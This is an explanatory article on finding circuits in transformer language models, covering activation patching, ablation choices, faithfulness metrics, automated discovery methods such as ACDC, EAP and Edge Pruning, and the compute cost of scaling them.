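# Why minimal, faithful circuits are hard to find in large language models

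## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour. In a language model, the behaviour might be adding two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers who propose a circuit also claim that they can switch off the rest of the network without losing the behaviour, and experiments test this second claim.

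People want circuits to explain, audit or edit a behaviour. On auditing, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues that testing a model's outputs can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that detecting aims the outputs conceal also calls for looking inside the model. Editing is the most practical hope, because someone who knows which components produce a behaviour can try to change those and leave the others alone. The survey cautions that even correctly finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

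### The model as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position. In each layer, two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a name early in the sentence to the last word. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

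Because components only ever add, the stream after layer L is a plain sum, here with the rescaling between layers left out:

stream(L) = embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L

This sum lets researchers draw the model as a graph. A component in layer 10 receives the total of everything written before it, so each earlier output reaches it directly, whether or not it uses that output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) draws edges by splitting sums, so a function f(a + b) gets one edge from a and another from b. Under that rule, every component has an edge to every component in later layers, and to any later component in its own layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) writes the computation graph as G = (N, E),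 where the nodes N are the components and the edges E are the direct paths between them. A circuit C is a subset of those nodes and edges.

The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Including the embedding and the output, the graph has 158 nodes and, by the rule above, 11,611 edges. Each head has a query and a key input, which determine where it attends, and a value input, which determines what it copies. Drawing separate edges into these three inputs raises the count to 32,491.

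### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

An edge in this graph shows only that information could flow along it. The basic intervention for testing whether the model relies on an edge is activation patching. Researchers replace one component's activation with the value it takes on another prompt and measure how the output changes.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced an example that later papers keep using, called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", with "Mary". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts have the same length and differ only in the one word that determines the answer.

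*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three passes through the model. The figures here are invented. On the clean run, the experimenter stores every activation and measures the logit difference, the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, which is +3. On the corrupted run, the names have traded roles and the difference is −3. On the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the clean prompt again but overwrites the output of a single head with the value stored from the corrupted run. The model then recomputes everything downstream from the altered value. If the logit difference falls from +3 to +1.8, replacing that head's output lowered it by 1.2 points.

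Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that signals only that a name comes next gives much the same output on both, so patching it changes little, even if the head is useful. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones in the corrupted prompt would also reveal components that detect whether a name has occurred twice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise small changes while exploring and broad ones to confirm a finished circuit.

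Subtracting John's logit to get the logit difference cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally. Logits also suit the additive stream, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to the difference, whereas adding 2 to one logit may change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the measure, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness, however. A corrupted model gives the wrong name a high probability, so a patch that simply damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong name's logit and be mistaken for progress towards the right name.

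### Breaking a part and restoring it

The patched run above is an example of noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether breaking the part hurts performance. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether restoring the part helps performance. The two tests often give different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy arrangements. Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both work. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason, so denoising single components finds only C. Now suppose that either A or B is enough. Noising A alone has no visible effect because B still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. Real transformers contain both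 patterns. Heads that depend on an earlier head's output resemble the first arrangement, and heads that can replace each other resemble the second.

Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. A clean activation from layer 10 already contains the results of the clean computation in layers 1 to 9, so patching it into the corrupted run may restore the whole behaviour even though most of the circuit lies upstream. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit.

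Path patching is a finer version of both experiments that tests a single edge instead of a whole node. The experimenter changes what one component passes to one chosen recipient and leaves the component's other outgoing edges alone.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies from prompt to prompt (which name it is) and keeps what stays constant (that it is a name). Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, so it amounts to noising. Heimersheim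 and Nanda prefer it to the other two because it allows a controlled comparison and tends to keep the network closer to states it would reach on ordinary text.

Using the mean also requires choosing which prompts to average over. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is a clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately within each template, the sentence pattern from which they generated prompts, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Such choices matter because, as Makou and colleagues warn, the ablation method may change which circuit is found for the same model and task.

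### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a complete circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it at once and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Rai and colleagues, in line with earlier work, score the result like this:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, a model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) sets the scale so that 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit and 1 means it matches the full model.

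In the earlier invented example, the full model scores +3. If the ablation uses activations from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit behaves as if it had received that prompt and scores −3. A circuit that scores +2.1 then has a normalised score of (2.1 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.85. The plain ratio of 2.1 to 3 is 0.70, so the same circuit can look better or worse depending on whether its author normalised. A normalised score can also go above 1, as with a circuit that scores +3.6 and gets 6.6 / 6 = 1.1, or below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

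A score above 1 usually means that the circuit has left out components that make the right answer less likely. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, separately measures two goals, finding a circuit that performs well and finding one that behaves like the model. If the purpose is to explain what the model does, a score of 1.1 is as far off as a score of 0.9.

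### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with names, places and objects that are each a single token. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

They began at the output and worked backwards with path patching. They first found three heads, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), for which corrupting the direct path to the logits caused a large drop in performance. These heads attended strongly to the indirect object, Mary in the example, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed the internal vectors for various names through each head's weights and recorded how often the same name came out among the top five logits. This happened more than 95%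 of the time for all three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that made these three attend to Mary rather than John, and for what those earlier heads depended on. Later work, such as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automated this kind of tracing.

The result was a set of 26 heads in seven classes:

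| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has already occurred, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
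| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

Together, the heads carry out a procedure a person could follow: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The paper reports that the circuit is 1.1% of the model, but that figure counts pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of GPT-2 small's 144. When the researchers mean-ablated all attention-head outputs outside the circuit, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This is a plain ratio of the two logit differences, which equals the normalised score only if the empty circuit scores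 zero. The researchers also left all the MLP blocks running. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads could not do the task alone.

The appendix of "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that removing the two negative name movers from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's.

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, and the share of prompts on which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control where the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort, but the result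 is some evidence that the explanation captures how the model works.

A high score alone does not show that a circuit is correct. For comparison, the same researchers assembled a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, and it scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. They therefore required a circuit to be faithful (it performs the task about as well as the whole model), complete (it contains every component the model uses for the task) and minimal (it contains nothing irrelevant to the task). They report that the 26-head circuit failed the hardest of the resulting tests. Four years later, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is still rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

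## How circuits are searched for, and what scale does to the search

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, deciding at each step which heads to test next. Most automatic methods instead test or score every edge in the graph. The amount of computation then becomes the main problem, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

### Counting the edges

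In a model with L layers, numbered from 0, each with H heads and one MLP block, layer b reads from 1 + (H + 1)b sources, which are the embedding and the H + 1 components of every earlier layer. Each head in layer b receives three edges from every source, one each for its query, key and value inputs. The layer's MLP block receives one edge from every source and one from each head in the same layer. The output receives one edge from the embedding and one from every component. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) adds up these edges to check the total number of edges for GPT-2 small.

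In the table, S is the sum of 1 + (H + 1)b over all layers, which is 870 for GPT-2 small and 16,400 for the larger model.

| Edges into | Formula | 12 layers, 12 heads (GPT-2 small) | 32 layers, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3H × S | 31,320 | 1,574,400 |
| MLP blocks | S + LH | 1,014 | 17,424 |
| Output | 1 + (H + 1)L | 157 | 1,057 |
| Total | | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

The larger model has the shape of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The count includes separate query, key and value inputs for every head, but in Llama-3.1 four heads share each key and value. Counting each shared input once lowers the total to about 806,000.

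Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give the number of forward passes needed to score every edge by exact patching as 2 × edges × samples, with one patched and one unpatched pass for each edge and prompt pair. With 1,000 pairs, that is 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 3.2 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model. Storing the unpatched results would eliminate almost half of these passes. Each pass through the larger model also takes about 65 times as much arithmetic, so scoring all its edges takes roughly 3,000 times as much arithmetic in total. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only for IOI on GPT-2 small because of the amount of computation required.

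Searching only edges between neighbouring layers would shrink the graph but miss most of the edges that searches find. In the circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia, a family of small open models, edges that skip at least one layer made up 62.2% of edges in the 70-million-parameter model and 88.7% in the 410-million-parameter one. The share of the graph's edges included in the circuits also tended to fall as models grew, from 30.9% at 70 million parameters to 2.8% at 1.4 billion.

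Even exact scores describe each edge on its own. Testing how edges interact takes much more computation, because GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) projected that testing every pair within circuits a search had already found would take less than a day in only 15 of 32 cases.

### Cutting edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced, automates the backwards tracing that researchers had done by hand. It measures damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. The algorithm works as follows:

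1. Start with the full graph and go to the output node.
2. Cut one edge into that node by patching it from the corrupted prompt.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. After trying every edge into the node, move to the next node back and repeat.

One test of ACDC used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five component types from theirs.

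The algorithm tests each edge once, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, judge that it cannot handle models with billions of parameters or datasets of more than a few hundred examples.

ACDC is also greedy, so it never reconsiders a cut. If either of two edges is enough to carry the behaviour, ACDC cuts whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The ACDC paper reports one case in which testing the edges in a different order changed the result. The threshold τ limits the damage from each cut but not the total, so 1,000 cuts that each move the circuit just under τ further from the full model can leave it nearly 1,000τ away.

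*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found the same problem in transformers that fit mathematical formulas to data. A greedy method similar to ACDC often got stuck after an early cut and returned larger circuits than the paper's own method. Two of those larger circuits failed on new data.

The choice of replacement activations matters too. The ACDC paper tested the algorithm on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs.

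### Estimating every edge from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid running the model separately for each edge. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates what patching would do from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is:

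score(u→v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, aᵥ is v's input, and m is the measure, usually the logit difference. The gradient comes from the clean run. If corruption would shift the edge's value by 2 units and m falls by 0.3 per unit, the predicted change in m is −0.6.

For each pair of prompts, edge attribution patching (EAP) runs one forward pass on each prompt to get all the differences in activations, and one backward pass to get all the gradients. It then calculates each edge's score by multiplying these stored values. For 1,000 prompt pairs, EAP needs 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, however many edges the model has.

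The scores rank the edges, but the experimenter still has to choose which ones form the circuit. According to Rai and colleagues, experimenters usually take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on prompts held back for testing. The top edges may not connect the input to the output, so some methods instead start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that touches the circuit so far.

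The estimates are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching on a small model that completes argument names in Python documentation. The exact scores explained only 27% of the variance in the estimates, and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. EAP still did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at identifying the edges of circuits that humans had found. A circuit depends only on which edges rank highest, so estimates can be useful even when their sizes are wrong.

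However, agreement with a human-found circuit is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the human-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. For subject-verb agreement, which involves choosing "is" or "are" to suit the noun, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped heavily with the one from exact patching but still had poor faithfulness.

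A gradient describes only how m changes close to the clean activation. Suppose that m equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher activation. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers m by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With KL divergence as the measure, every edge gets a score of 0, because the divergence between the clean model and itself is at its minimum, where all the gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task measures such as the logit difference.

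### Averaging gradients along a path

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" introduced EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. It measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the change in activation. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in activation, 2, gives the correct effect, 1.

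The method has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' embeddings and runs the rest of the model on the result, so the compute it needs grows with the number of points on the path, commonly five. EAP-IG-activations blends each layer's activations separately, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. With five points and 32 layers, it takes 160 steps for each prompt pair.

These methods need little computation compared with exact patching, but it adds up when a procedure ranks the edges repeatedly. "Circuit Condensation" alternates such rankings with further training of the model. A run took 0.33 hours on GPT-2 and 17.5 hours on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using a single A100 graphics processor. Ranking and evaluation took up most of that time.

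Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in how EAP-IG averages. Let the input move in a straight line from the corrupted prompt x₀ to the clean prompt x₁ as α goes from 0 to 1. Let M be the output measure and a one of the numbers that an edge carries. EAP-IG scores that number by integrated gradients:

IG(a) = [a(x₁) − a(x₀)] × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂a) dα

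Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), scores it by its conductance:

Cond(a) = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂a) × (da/dα) dα

In both cases, the edge's score is the sum over all the numbers it carries. In practice, the computer divides the path into K steps, and the difference is easier to see there:

IG ≈ Σ (gradient at step k) × (total change in a) / K

Cond ≈ Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in a during step k)

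EAP-IG gives every gradient along the path the same weight, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. In a transformer, an activation may hardly change for most of the path and then jump. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changes over that part of the path.

Wu and colleagues prove that this matters for ranking. When a function is a sum of separate branches, they require that a branch always receive a larger absolute score if patching it changes the total more. Conductance has this property, which they call additive order preservation, but integrated gradients does not. The following invented example has two branches and divides the path into two halves. "Slope" is how much the output rises per unit of activation.

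| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at start, middle and end | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 1, 10 |
| Slope in each half | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| True effect of patching the branch | 10 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 × (1 + 1)/2 = 10 | 10 × (4 + 0)/2 = 20 |
| Conductance | 1×5 + 1×5 = 10 | 4×1 + 0×9 = 4 |

Branch B has a steep slope only while its activation moves from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients apply half of that slope to the whole change of 10, so they rank B first. Conductance recovers both true effects because the branches are summed. The slope of one branch therefore doesn't depend on the others, and adding up its slope times its change in activation gives exactly what it contributed.

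The proof covers only branches that add up separately. In a transformer, later layers mix the outputs of earlier ones in more complicated ways, and Wu and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement. In their tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's. The measured benefit was that CEAP's circuits changed less, or at least no more, with a new sample of prompts.

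### Learning which edges to keep

All the gradient scores above treat edges one at a time. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses them together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, which it adjusts by gradient descent. The input to component i becomes:

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the clean output of an earlier component j and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Random sampling with clipping encourages masks to settle at exactly 0 or 1, and a final cut-off, for example 0.5, turns any that remain in between into a yes or no.

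Bhaskar and colleagues first tried masks on edges alone, but found it hard to remove enough edges during training. They added a second mask for each node, so that switching off one node removes all its outgoing edges.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" tested its method on GPT-2 small with held-out prompts, while earlier work had usually tested circuits on the prompts used to find them. For IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers. On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template, it did about as well as ACDC and EAP, and outperformed them only when the circuits were very sparse.

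Masking each edge mainly increases memory use, because components no longer share one residual stream. Each reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store all those outputs separately. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) considers edge-level pruning too computationally demanding for large models and learns masks for whole blocks, heads and neurons instead. Edge Pruning is approximate because it uses fractional masks during training. A component can then receive a blend of clean and corrupted activations that it would never receive in the finished circuit, so a mask that works at 0.6 may not work when rounded to 1.

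### Regression in place of interventions

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, does without patching altogether. It runs the model normally on many prompts, stores the activations, and tries to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. The prediction is a lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

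minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the stored activations, and A holds a coefficient for each possible connection, with connections from later to earlier components fixed at zero. The penalty λ drives weak coefficients to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit. The problem is convex, so unlike mask learning, the optimisation cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes.

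Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. They counted the edges that differed between each circuit the method found and the known one.

| Method | Average edge errors | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. A version with nonlinear regression reduced the average error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

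Regression finds activations that vary together, and two components can vary together without either influencing the other. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They also acknowledge that masks optimise faithfulness directly and so offer guarantees that CircuitLasso doesn't. They leave a comparison of the two methods to future work. Their largest experiment used a model with 9 billion parameters, but it ranked learned features within a single layer and did not search the edges of the whole model.

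### How the methods compare

Papers test their methods on different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* runs many of these methods on the same four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark excludes model-task pairs where the model performs badly, leaving 11 pairs.

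Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to half. "MIB" plots faithfulness f against k, the share of edges kept, and calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f| dk

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) measures a circuit's performance, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, and 0 is best. Some CMD scores are below, with a dash where the method needed too much compute to run.

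| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, hard ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| UGS (a learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

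"MIB" names EAP-IG-inputs the best method overall. EAP-IG-inputs clearly beats EAP on CPR, averaging 1.56 across the 11 combinations against 0.93. On CMD the averages are closer, at 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.075 for EAP, and EAP does better on the two hardest Llama tasks in the table.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. It also scored 0.28 on a model with a known IOI circuit, where random edges scored 0.44 and a perfect ranking would score 1. "MIB" suggests two reasons: the long runtime limited the number of examples, and even an exact score for one edge may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

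The area scores barely reflect how well a method finds very small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges occupy only 1% of the horizontal axis, so a method whose circuits are useless below that size and perfect above it would have a CMD of about 0.01. For the Llama model, 1% is 8,000 to 16,000 edges, depending on how one counts the shared keys and values.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used "MIB" for an open competition in 2025. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report, three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods:

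- Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. It had the strongest CPR results, with 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs.
- Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They resampled the prompts, discarded edges whose scores switched between positive and negative, and fixed the share of positive edges. They then chose the circuit with integer linear programming, a technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD results.
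- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output, and did well for IOI on GPT-2.

These gains did not carry over evenly to other models and tasks. The combination that won on CPR has results only for GPT-2 and Qwen, the two smallest models. Nikankin and colleagues' method has results for Llama, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The path method scored 0.57 for IOI on Qwen, not far from random.

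### The largest models searched

The largest well-documented search over individual edges is still Bhaskar and colleagues' 2024 search of CodeLlama-13B. The model has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers with 40 heads each. The formula above gives 3,877,661 edges, in line with the 3.88 million they report. They had to split the search across multiple graphics processors to fit it in memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for two circuits that evaluate logical expressions built from "true" and "false", one using prompts with instructions and the other using prompts with worked examples. Each circuit kept about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,500, and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the circuit found with worked examples also performed well on prompts with instructions.

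*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) claims a larger result, a circuit with 489 nodes and 9,234 edges for factual questions in Llama-70B, with a behaviour-preservation score of 0.81. This claim needs caution because factual questions are the only natural-language task the paper lists for that model. The edge count also may not be comparable with those above, because the method decomposes attribution graphs, whose nodes are often learned features rather than heads and MLP blocks.

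Researchers had already applied activation patching to a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, in 2023. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the answer. The study tested whole components instead of searching the edges between them. Its explanation of how the heads worked held only partly when the researchers replaced the usual answer letters with random ones.

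## What a faithfulness score measures

Most of these search methods end with the same test. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and, if the output barely changes, concludes that the intact model uses this circuit for the task.

That conclusion assumes that the score describes the circuit itself, and so would be about the same under any sensible ablation. It also assumes that the retained components do the same work when the rest of the network is ablated as they do in the intact model, and that the circuit matches the intact model on individual prompts as well as on average. Even if all of this is true, the test shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The intact model may rely on another route to the same answer.

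### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that an experimenter has to make when ablating a model to test a circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Heads and MLP blocks; heads split into query, key and value inputs; single neurons; learned features |
| Type of component to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
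| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or the result of adding random noise to the input |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Break a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set of components | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and his co-authors compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

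Ablating whole paths is the most precise option, because it can separate a signal that travels through heads A and B from one that travels through A alone. But it is rarely practical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each head counts as having a single input, every layer of GPT-2 small multiplies the number of paths by 26, so its 12 layers contain about 95 quadrillion paths.

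The direction and the set of components together determine what a good circuit should do:

| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour stays |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

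Researchers have tested faithfulness by restoring the circuit and by ablating everything else. Restoring the circuit is the less strict test because the clean signal can leave a circuit component along an edge outside the circuit and still reach the output. In a clean run, ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

### Published circuits under other ablations

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% for the IOI circuit came from mean-ablating nodes, at all token positions except those that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and scored the same circuit again:

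- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, including those in the circuit's specification, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement values raised the score steadily. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.

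Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges between heads at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most directly. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%. Miller's team points out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives much higher scores. The following invented example shows how this can happen:

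| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

For the same circuit and the same outputs, the ratio of the averages is 7.8 / 9.1 = 86%, while the average of the ratios is 253%.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One completes argument names in Python docstrings (the documentation inside a function). Its edges scored much better under mean ablation than under resampling. Its scores were low when Miller and colleagues kept it only at the token positions specified in the original work, which suggests that the circuit is also important at other positions.

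The other circuit recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model reduces it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model gives that athlete's sport instead. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, no better than the empty circuit, but it scored far higher under mean ablation. The circuit was proposed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to be complete, so the low score doesn't refute the original claim.

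### Why different ablations call for different circuits

Some of these disagreements arise because each ablation removes different information. Miller's team showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge replaces its value with an identical one, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, and the model fails.

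This also explains why ACDC did well on compiled circuits when it replaced activations with zeros but poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs (resampling). The reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resampling instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

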